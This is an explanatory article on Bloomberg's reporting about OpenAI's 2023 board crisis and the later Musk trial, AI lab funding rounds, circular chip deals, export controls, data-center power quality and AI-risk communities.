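# Bloomberg's coverage of AI labs, chips and risk

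## OpenAI's 2023 board crisis in Bloomberg's reporting and Matt Levine's columns

Bloomberg LP is a private company in New York that sells financial data. Its main product is the Bloomberg Terminal, a subscription system that traders, bankers and fund managers use for prices, news and messaging. The company also runs Bloomberg News, a large newsroom whose work includes the magazine Bloomberg Businessweek, television and podcasts. Bloomberg Opinion is a separate section that publishes unsigned editorials and signed columns, which give the columnists' own views. In stories about companies, Bloomberg's reporters often rely on "people familiar with the matter". These are sources who have private knowledge of a deal or dispute and whom the reporter agrees not to name, so readers cannot tell what they stand to gain.

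OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. Profits for investors in that arm were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure. The operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). Microsoft had invested or pledged about $13 billion by late 2023 but had no seat on the board.

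### The firing and the talks

In June 2023 Emily Chang of Bloomberg told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had an incredible amount of power, and asked why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," Altman answered, in an exchange that Analytics India Magazine later reprinted. He added that the board could fire him, and that he thought this was important. On 17 November the board fired him, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said the board had turned out to be unable to fire Altman, "and that was bad".

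Bloomberg's best reporting that weekend was on money and who was negotiating with whom. On 19 November Edward Ludlow and Ashlee Vance reported that Altman had spent the previous weeks raising money in the Middle East for a chip company, code-named Tigris, that would compete with Nvidia. Their story, which also ran in Fortune as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*, listed SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Abu Dhabi investor Mubadala among those he had talked to. Altman wanted tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and a separate hardware device. At the time, OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and he urged some investors who had missed out to consider his new ventures instead.

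The same story gave much less detail about the reason for the firing. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had differed over AI safety, the speed of development and commercialization, and Bloomberg added that his side ventures complicated an already strained relationship. The story also quoted a memo from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who denied that the decision had anything to do with the company's safety or financial practices and called it "a breakdown in communication". These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither was attributed to a named director who had voted.

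*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), a second report that Sunday, covered the talks on his return. Altman wanted the existing directors gone. They had agreed in principle to resign, then declined to do so formally while they vetted successors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was leading the negotiations between the factions. Bloomberg's sources also said, correctly, that Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would join the new board. The talks failed that night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive.

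Nadella appeared on Bloomberg Television the next day. "Surprises are bad," he told Chang, and said Microsoft would want "some governance changes", but would not say whether that meant a board seat. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) noted that he also avoided saying whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee yet, though he had already announced Altman's move to the company. He said Microsoft would work with Altman wherever Altman ended up.

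By then more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Shirin Ghaffary obtained an internal memo in which Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, told staff that management was in "intense discussions" with Altman, Shear and the board but would get no final answer that evening. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in 'Intense Discussions' to Quell Potential Staff Mutiny* (2023) also gave Altman's side of the commercial argument, which was that every question to ChatGPT used expensive computing power, demand had outrun supply, and new revenue was a necessity.

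The story's sourcing was also weaker. On Sunday, one unnamed person had made the point about safety and speed; by Tuesday, Bloomberg was stating without attribution that it lay "at the heart of the divide". The story also called effective altruism, a movement with ties to some of the directors, "pseudo-philosophical", a judgment that belongs in a column rather than a news report. Later that day, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) was more careful. It described "an information vacuum" and reported that even Shear did not know why the board had acted, and that he would not stay unless the directors told him in writing. In a marked box, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm, forecast that Altman's return would probably strengthen Microsoft, especially if it obtained a board seat.

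*Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), a round-up with dated entries, shows that rivals beat Bloomberg to several of the main facts. The Information reported the staff's arguments over safety on the first evening. Axios obtained Lightcap's memo, and the journalist Kara Swisher reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, was central to the ouster. The New York Times later found that Altman had tried to push a director off the board over a research paper she had co-written. Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a dangerous discovery, but a source told The Verge that the board had received no such letter. Eric Newcomer, who writes a newsletter on start-ups, gave the account that has held up best. His sources told him that some directors thought Altman was dishonest and believed they could not oversee the company if they could not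 rely on what he told them.

### What the Musk trial added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft for abandoning the nonprofit mission. Most of the people in Bloomberg's 2023 stories testified under oath at the trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026. Former directors said they had removed Altman for a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Safety was among their concerns, as the early reports had said, but the directors did not put it first, as those reports had.

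Sutskever's part also looks different from Chang and colleagues' account, in which he led the directors. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and he had earlier said the document he compiled was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he began collecting material at the request of one or more independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls that either Adam D'Angelo alone or D'Angelo together with Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley asked him for the screenshots.

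The largest correction concerns Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive on the Friday. Bloomberg had listed her first among the executives pushing for Altman's return, but Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. She may well have held that view and still wanted him back once the company was falling apart. The Sunday story did not allow for that possibility, and its account of executives united behind Altman was too simple.

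Court documents also showed what Nadella had meant by governance changes. According to files that GeekWire reviewed, Microsoft's lawyers had a new subsidiary ready by that Saturday night to take in Altman and his colleagues, which Nadella estimated would cost about $25 billion. On Tuesday, the day after his interview with Chang, Nadella and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, were vetting candidates for OpenAI's board by text message. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". Nadella testified that OpenAI's people had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Microsoft did not take a board seat, the condition that Bloomberg Intelligence had stressed, but it still got much of the influence that a seat would have given it.

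None of this is a finding about Altman's honesty. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for two hours and decided that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted this advisory verdict. The jury never reached Musk's main claim. Altman gave his own account in later Bloomberg interviews. According to Quartz, he told one interviewer that the board had asked him almost at once to come back, and that he was angriest when it then named Shear, which he called "real deception". At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. He replied, "I believe so," which was different from the answer he had given Chang.

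### Levine on who controlled OpenAI

Matt Levine, a former Goldman Sachs banker, writes the newsletter Money Stuff for Bloomberg Opinion. He had no inside account of the firing and wrote instead about OpenAI's legal structure. On 20 November he wrote that "the board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none" (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). But the investors had the money, and the staff could leave. If everyone went to Microsoft with Altman, the directors would keep legal control of a company with no staff.

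Levine also imagined the contract working exactly as written. In a hypothetical recorded in Willison (2023), OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, its board pays the investors their capped return and says "bye", and the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to those terms. The joke depends on the terms being real, and it shows how little importance anyone had given them.

Levine's column of the following day, *OpenAI*, treats the company as an ordinary charity with a common problem. A charity's staff do the work and care about their jobs, while its directors just attend meetings and can care only about the mission. OpenAI had an extreme case of this. To be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most tasks), it had to hire people who were more enthusiastic about AI than its mission called for. The staff also held shares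 they were about to sell at the $86 billion valuation.

In their letter, OpenAI's staff complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine replied that this was perfectly true in principle, because the mission was to build AGI on the condition that it is safe. If it isn't, somebody has to "delete the code and burn down the building", and that job falls to the board because the staff are too invested in the work to do it.

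Levine called the directors meddling outsiders and said that if he had to bet, he would bet on the staff's judgement rather than the board's. He also saw a practical flaw in destroying the company, because competitors would hire everyone and the dangerous AI, if there was one, would get built somewhere else.

Toner's testimony supports most of this. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports her saying that Microsoft's offer to hire the staff "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the threat to leave credible. But the claim that "the investors have none" needs correcting. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court files, gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes of structure and any merger or dissolution. Those rights did not cover choosing the chief executive,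 so Levine was right about the firing itself. On the 2019 terms, however, the directors would have needed Microsoft's consent to dissolve the company formally or to merge it with the rival lab Anthropic, an idea that Sutskever confirmed the board had discussed after the firing.

Dave Lee, another Bloomberg columnist, attributed the same events to personality. Altman could not be removed even though, unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, he held no stock, and Lee took this as proof that the cult of the founder was alive. Levine's explanation seems better, because Altman's popularity got people to sign a letter, but Microsoft's job offers gave them somewhere to work if they left OpenAI.

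### The profit waterfall

A year later OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, which meant replacing Microsoft's claim on future profits with shares. Levine worked through what the claim was worth in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024). The claim was a profit waterfall, a schedule that divides each successive slice of profits differently. The Wall Street Journal had published the schedule with one number missing. Microsoft would get nothing from the first $194 million of OpenAI's profits, 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and 49% of everything after that until it reached its cap, after which it would get nothing.

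Levine said he did not know the cap on Microsoft's returns, so he used ten times its $13.75 billion investment, or $137.5 billion, as an illustration. In that example, Microsoft collects about $13 billion from the 75% slice and needs another $124.5 billion to reach the cap. At 49 cents on the dollar, that takes a further $254 billion of OpenAI's profits, so Microsoft hits the cap when total profits reach about $272 billion.

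| OpenAI's total lifetime profits | Microsoft receives | Microsoft's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 60% |
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | 73.5% |
| $20 billion | $14.2 billion | 71% |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | 51.8% |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | 13.75% |

The $157 billion row uses OpenAI's valuation at the time as a crude stand-in for its expected profits. Levine admitted that this mixes the present value of future profits with the profits themselves.

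The table shows why Levine predicted an odd negotiation. Above about $17.5 billion, Microsoft's percentage shrinks as OpenAI becomes more successful. Microsoft's bankers at Morgan Stanley would therefore argue that OpenAI was worth little, and OpenAI's bankers at Goldman Sachs would argue that it was worth a fortune. According to the court files, Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion and Goldman at $353 billion. Levine correctly predicted which bank's valuation would be higher, but he exaggerated the gap. He joked that the two sides would ask for 75% and 10%. The banks' figures, put through his waterfall, give Microsoft about 52% and 39%.

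The restructuring closed in October 2025. According to the joint statement that OpenAI published, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, or "roughly 27 percent" counting all owners, which implies a company worth $500 billion. Levine's illustrative cap of $137.5 billion is 27.5% of that value, which looks remarkably close to Microsoft's stake. However, this comparison was made after the fact and comes neither from his column nor from the companies.

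Microsoft's 27% stake does not establish what the cap was. New investors had already diluted everyone's shares. Without recent funding rounds, Microsoft held 32.5%, according to the part of the statement that Sherwood News quotes. A $137.5 billion cap yields that share only if OpenAI is worth about $423 billion. The stake was also part of a larger deal, in which OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work.

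The trial then brought out a January 2023 Microsoft memo that put the target return at $92 billion, as Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the money invested, and the target was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. Two such increases would bring it to about $132 billion, or 26.5% of $500 billion. This cap is built quite differently from Levine's but comes just as close to 27%, which is a good reason to distrust the match.

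Later writers have nonetheless treated the illustration as a finding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that Levine "estimated" the old cap at about $272 billion. That total happened to be close to the one given by David Schizer, a tax scholar who testified for Musk. Schizer said OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay off all its investors under the 2023 agreement, before the annual increases. Microsoft's part of that was $92 billion, though, not $137.5 billion.

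Levine (2025) returned to the structure in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, published in May 2025 just after OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new company. In his "dumb simple model", a nonprofit with a mission is in charge, a for-profit company does the work and raises the money, and different investors hold different claims on the company's future cash. The October deal turned those claims into ordinary shares. Control is still unusual. The nonprofit owns about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft, yet Taylor, who now chairs it, testified that its board controls the for-profit company. Musk's lawyer pointed out that nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board and asked which was really controlling the other, much the same question Levine had asked in November 2023.

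### Foundering

In June 2024, Bloomberg released *Foundering: The OpenAI Story*, a five-part podcast about Altman by its reporter Ellen Huet. Huet presents the firing as part of his whole career, from his first start-up through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once led, to OpenAI. She examines his talent for gaining power and whether someone so good at it should be trusted with a technology he has called dangerous. The evidence is largely interviews and recollection, which is weaker than sworn testimony and open to old grudges. But the series appeared almost two years before the trial, and it dealt with Altman's character, which the former directors would later give as their reason for acting. The daily stories of November 2023 had focused on valuations and board seats and said little about his character.

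## Bloomberg's reporting on AI funding, chips and data centers

Valuations were a strong part of Bloomberg's coverage in November 2023, and they are also the easiest part to check, because most funding rounds end with a public announcement. A company's pre-money valuation is what investors agree it is worth before they invest, and its post-money valuation is that amount plus the money raised.

### Two Anthropic rounds

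On 7 January 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival, was raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new investment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Coatue Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, planned to lead the round and that the total might change. By 11 February, the round was set to bring in more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Anthropic announced the next day that it had raised $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026).

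The next round followed within weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026), published on 29 April, reported that Anthropic had not accepted any of the offers and that talks were at "a very early stage". The Financial Times was the first to report agreed terms. According to Quartz, it reported in mid-May that Anthropic would raise $30 billion at a $900 billion pre-money valuation, and it named four lead investors who would each put in at least $2 billion. Bloomberg then named the same four firms and reported that the round would exceed $30 billion and could close that week, according to Chowdhry's summary in *Anthropic Reportedly Raising Over $30 Billion At $900+ Billion Valuation*. On 28 May Anthropic announced a $65 billion round.

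| Round | Bloomberg's report | Announced result | Pre-money value, by subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–February 2026 | $10 billion at $350 billion pre-money | $30 billion at $380 billion post-money | $350 billion |
| April–May 2026 | More than $30 billion at over $900 billion | $65 billion at $965 billion post-money | $900 billion |

The valuations Bloomberg reported for Anthropic's funding rounds held, but the company raised far more money than Bloomberg had reported. A lead investor negotiates the price per share, and if others want to join, the company can sell them more shares at that price. Selling more shares dilutes existing shareholders further. On the January terms, new investors would have owned 2.8% of Anthropic, but they ended up with 7.9%. In May, the new investors' share went from about 3.2% on the reported terms to 6.7%.

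However, not all of the May increase was new demand. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) noted that several billion dollars came from Google under a commitment it had already announced. Two weeks earlier, Quartz had written that the big technology companies were not expected to take part.

### OpenAI's unfinished round

At the end of September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as interim funding after Altman postponed a stock market listing. The story, which The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), described the talks as early and cited one unnamed person's claim that investors were driving the demand. Two weeks earlier, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* had said that "we and others" were reporting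 talks at $1.2 trillion or more.

Later reports undercut the claim about demand. Reuters found that OpenAI was hurrying to sign up investors before Anthropic's listing (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*). By 25 October the valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, with Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Six days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to about $20 billion because some investors had cut their commitments in a sell-off of AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

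OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion by 6 November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But on 1 December the Financial Times still put it at about $11 billion, and reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes one adviser describing "lots of arm twisting" with existing backers. So the round remains open, at a valuation 11% below the one Bloomberg reported, and has raised between a third and a half of the amount Bloomberg reported.

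Bloomberg probably described OpenAI's hopes accurately. But OpenAI's September figure was an asking price, which is much weaker evidence of what investors will pay than the offers investors were making in the Anthropic stories.

The September story also contained a revenue figure that readers could easily misread. One person told Bloomberg that OpenAI's run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) had grown by 70% since July. Bloomberg had reported in August that the run rate topped $40 billion, and by September many outlets were reporting $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the true figure at $50 billion.

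The gap came from accounting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Investors had wanted comparable figures, so OpenAI's number had been "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method. Bloomberg's 70% could refer to either version. Growth of 70% from $40 billion would give $68 billion, close to the inflated number, but the same growth from a July level of about $29 billion would give the correct $50 billion.

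### Circular deals

OpenAI spends much of its money on computing power, and some of that money comes from the companies it buys from. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025), by Emily Forgash and Agnee Ghosh, describes these arrangements. It begins with a September 2025 agreement for Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would use the money to help build data centers filled with Nvidia's chips, so part of the investment would return to Nvidia as sales.

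Oracle was part of a longer loop of spending. The day after the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI confirmed a $300 billion data center deal with Oracle, which was spending billions on Nvidia chips for the sites, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI and Nvidia Are at the Centre of a Trillion-Dollar Circular Investment*.

A simple example shows why a supplier would do this. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 in OpenAI, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. At a 75% profit margin, those chips cost Nvidia $25 to make. Nvidia gets its $100 back and has really paid only $25 for $100 of OpenAI shares. If OpenAI fails, the shares are worthless and Nvidia has given the chips away, though it recorded $100 of sales.

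Some of the money doesn't return to Nvidia, because data centers also need land, buildings and electricity. But Nvidia sells them specialized networking equipment as well as chips. On a July 2023 episode of Odd Lots, Bloomberg's markets podcast, Brannin McBee of the cloud company CoreWeave explained that the chips in a training cluster need this kind of networking to work together as one machine.

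The deal with AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, instead let OpenAI take a stake in its supplier. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and AMD gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants covered up to 160 million shares, about 10% of AMD, at one cent each, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom*. OpenAI would receive the warrants in stages, as AMD delivered chips, the partners met technical milestones and AMD's stock hit price targets.

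AMD's shares jumped 29% to $213 on the news, which added about $78 billion to its market value. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*, imagined a negotiation in which OpenAI asks for six gigawatts of chips and AMD replies, "That will be $78 billion." The joke is that the announcement alone creates enough stock market value to pay the bill. At $213 a share, all the warrants would be worth about $34 billion, so AMD's other shareholders would keep more than half of the gain if it lasted.

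Ten days before Forgash and Ghosh's article, Fortune (2025) had already described "interlocking rings of circularity" around Nvidia and pointed out that many of its deals were too small for the company to report individually. Bloomberg added a graphic that put Nvidia at the center of a web of arrows. One post of it drew four million views on X, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The graphic made the structure easy to grasp, but an arrow for a plan worth "up to" $100 billion looks much like one for money that has already moved.

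#### Bubble or ordinary vendor financing?

Bloomberg's article described a growing concern that the deals were "artificially propping up the trillion-dollar AI boom", as quoted in NextDraft's *Circle Perk*. The usual precedent is Cisco, which in the late 1990s lent telecom companies and start-ups the money to buy its network equipment and counted the purchases as revenue. When the dot-com bubble burst, many of the customers defaulted and Cisco wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars in loans. In the AI deals, the same few companies are one another's investors, suppliers and customers, so one failure could hurt all of them. OpenAI looked the most vulnerable, and an analyst quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI’s massive spending raises sustainability questions* (2025) said it was "in no position to make any of these commitments".

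Defenders reply that vendor financing is ordinary. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and the demand for cars is still real because people want them and most repay the loans. The main question is whether customers outside the loop will pay for the final product. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told Bloomberg TV that the partnership was a "virtuous, positive cycle", which Siegler quotes with some suspicion.

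So far, the evidence on final demand has favored the defenders. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $45 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's has reached $50 billion. But OpenAI signed about $1 trillion of computing deals in 2025, according to the Financial Times. That equals 20 years of OpenAI's revenue at the current rate. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion. Real demand for AI could be large and still not cover everything OpenAI has ordered.

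In *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*, Levine (2025) considers funding from the lender's side, writing that "The essence of finance is time travel." A company that will sell widgets in the future can borrow today to build the widget factory. The bank employs people who understand widgets, so it can model the factory's income and work out how much debt the factory can safely carry (quoted in OODA Loop, *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*). A technology start-up has no comparable record, and its backers are paying for the chance of a transformed future (from AllMind AI's summary of the column).

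This helps explain the circular deals. A bank can't easily model OpenAI's income in 2030, but a chip supplier has a reason to take the risk anyway, since it earns a large profit on the chips whether or not the borrower does well later. Levine's comparison also shows the danger, which is that the further ahead the income lies, the less anyone can check the loan against it.

#### What became of the Nvidia plan

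Nvidia put $30 billion into the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026, instead of making the $100 billion investment as announced. The round raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

By July, Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported. An arm of the Japanese investor SoftBank is developing the project. Nvidia was also considering financing OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). If the guarantee and the financing did not overlap, Nvidia's exposure would be six times the original plan.

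A guarantee requires no cash from Nvidia at the start. The developer borrows from outside lenders, who charge less because Nvidia promises to pay if OpenAI can't. But Nvidia would have to honor that promise just when a major customer had stopped buying its chips. Investors quickly saw the problem, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning. The price of insurance against default on its bonds made its largest intraday jump since active trading in those contracts began the previous November.

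### Chip export controls

Nvidia's sales also depend on what the US government lets it ship abroad, and Bloomberg often reported planned export rules days or months before the government announced them. In October 2024 it reported that US officials were discussing a limit on AI chip sales to individual countries. On 8 January 2025 it described the plan. Close allies would have almost unrestricted access, adversaries such as China and Russia would be shut out, and most other countries would each be limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips from 2025 to 2027. Companies that met US security standards could obtain more.

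The Commerce Department published the rule on 13 January, with the three groups that Bloomberg had described. The rule set the cap at 790 million units of processing performance, the department's own measure. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, counts for about 15,800 units, so the cap equals almost exactly 50,000 chips, closely matching Bloomberg's earlier report.

On 7 May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration planned to scrap the rule and write a new one. Nvidia's shares rose, and the Commerce Department confirmed the plan the same day. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department formally announced the withdrawal and promised a replacement, but did not publish one then.

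Both scoops were right. But an investor who used the January story to forecast Nvidia's foreign sales would have been misled within four months, because knowing the details of a rule is little help in predicting whether the next government will keep it.

### Data centers and the power supply

Bloomberg based its data center investigations on measurements rather than unnamed officials. *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse*, published in December 2024, examined the quality of electricity in American homes. Current from the grid should rise and fall in a smooth wave, 60 times a second. Large electronic loads can distort this wave, and engineers express the distortion, called harmonics, as a percentage. Sustained high levels can overheat motors and shorten the life of appliances.

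Bloomberg compared readings from about a million home sensors with a map of data centers from the research firm DC Byte. Whisker Labs sells and runs the sensors, which detect electrical faults before they cause fires. More than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from places within 50 miles of significant data center activity.

Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, disputed the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them. There are good reasons for caution. A sensor plugged into a home socket also picks up distortion from the appliances in that house, and Whisker Labs has a commercial interest in people worrying about their wiring. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers nearly 8,000 square miles, and data centers cluster around the same cities where most sensors are, so a large share of all readings, good or bad, would come from within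 50 miles of a data center. The analysis is a reason for utilities to measure harmonics on the lines that serve data centers and publish the results, which would test the link far better than distance can.

### The $1.3 trillion forecast

In June 2023 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, forecast that the generative AI market would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032. That is a 32.5-fold increase, or 41.6% a year, which matches the 42% the analysts gave. At that steady rate, the market would reach about $114 billion in 2025 and $161 billion in 2026.

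Hardware sales are already ahead of that forecast. The analysts had expected annual sales of AI servers to reach $132 billion in 2032. Nvidia's data center business took in about $131 billion in the nine months to October 2025, more than the forecast implies for the entire market that year. Some of Nvidia's sales are for other kinds of computing, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

The $1.3 trillion prediction is still neither safe nor cautious. The total includes revenue from servers, rented computing power, software, advertising and devices, so it counts some money more than once. When a customer pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle and Oracle pays Nvidia, the same dollar can appear as revenue three times. The early growth has also come mostly from companies building data centers, which they fund with profits from older businesses, investors' money and debt. The software and advertising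 parts of the forecast, which have six more years to run, depend on what people will pay to use AI.

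## AI risk and hype in Bloomberg's columns and magazine reporting

Bloomberg's reporters, columnists and editorial board have published conflicting views on how dangerous AI is and how quickly it will change work. Much of this writing is about the people who warn about AI rather than whether their warnings are right.

### Huet on the people who fear AI

In March 2023, eight months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, Businessweek published Ellen Huet's *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*. Huet, who later made the Foundering season on OpenAI, described two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, while rationalists try to keep their thinking free of bias, even when the conclusions are frightening. People in both movements helped start the field of AI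 safety, and many were influenced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades.

Large donors supported the work. Open Philanthropy, funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, increased its grants for protecting the long-term future from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Huet that she never understood how anyone could tell whether their work made AI safer. She thought people agreed that AI risk mattered because high-status colleagues did. She may well be right about many of them, but a belief adopted for social reasons can still be correct.

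The article's most serious material concerned the treatment of women. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a discussion on the rationalist forum LessWrong, reproduces long passages of it. Huet interviewed eight women and concluded that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common". Five women alleged sexual assault or misconduct by men in the community, and they often faced professional trouble afterwards. TIME had already published allegations from seven women connected to effective altruism. The AI researcher Keerthana Gopalakrishnan appears in both articles, so the two counts overlap. Neither article gives a rate of abuse that could be compared with other communities.

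Huet also claimed that opportunists used the prospect of doom to excuse abuse. This accusation needs separate evidence. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, recalled people dismissing allegations against prominent men as minor flaws compared with an AI apocalypse. Another woman said people had told her that allegations of misconduct harmed progress on AI safety. After complaints about a volunteer at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs rationality workshops, a committee there largely cleared him, writing that he was "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy". CFAR later apologized, disbanded the committee and banned him.

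This is good evidence that some people put the cause ahead of the complainants, but much weaker evidence that fear of AI made abuse more common. One LessWrong commenter offered an explanation that does not involve AI. Suppose 1% of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people with 100 women would have nine harassers for those 100 women, while an evenly split group of the same size would have five for 500 women. The first group would have nine times as many harassers per woman, even though the same share of men harass women in both groups.

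Other replies attacked the reporting. Several commenters thought two of the stories were about the same man, whom rationalist groups had already banned, and said Huet should have mentioned this. Another pointed out that organizers of an unofficial online meetup had still invited him to speak in 2020, and that nobody objected when they announced it on LessWrong. One woman who works on AI alignment said she had never experienced anything close to misconduct and called the article "extremely biased". Another woman in AI research said she had experienced abuse in these communities, and that the "minimization and denial" in the thread made her want to leave the forum. Both accounts can be true, because an abuser doesn't treat every woman he meets the same way.

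In a parallel thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, one commenter complained that the cases were old and mostly about rationalists. Another argued that reporters find only the survivors who are willing to talk, so five allegations probably understate the problem. The board of EV UK, an effective altruism charity, commissioned a law firm to investigate one man's conduct and its own staff's response, but it did so because of TIME's reporting rather than Huet's. Tasha McCauley, who issued the board's statement with Zabel, Beckstead and others, was also one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman that November.

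### Olson on who gains from alarm

Parmy Olson, who writes about technology for Bloomberg Opinion, focuses more on the companies. In February 2026 she responded to "Something Big Is Happening", a post by the entrepreneur and investor Matt Shumer that predicted AI would soon decimate professional jobs and had more than 80 million views on X. Olson wrote in *The AI panic ignores something important — the evidence* (2026) that the 4,783-word post cited no hard data showing that millions of office workers would soon lose their jobs.

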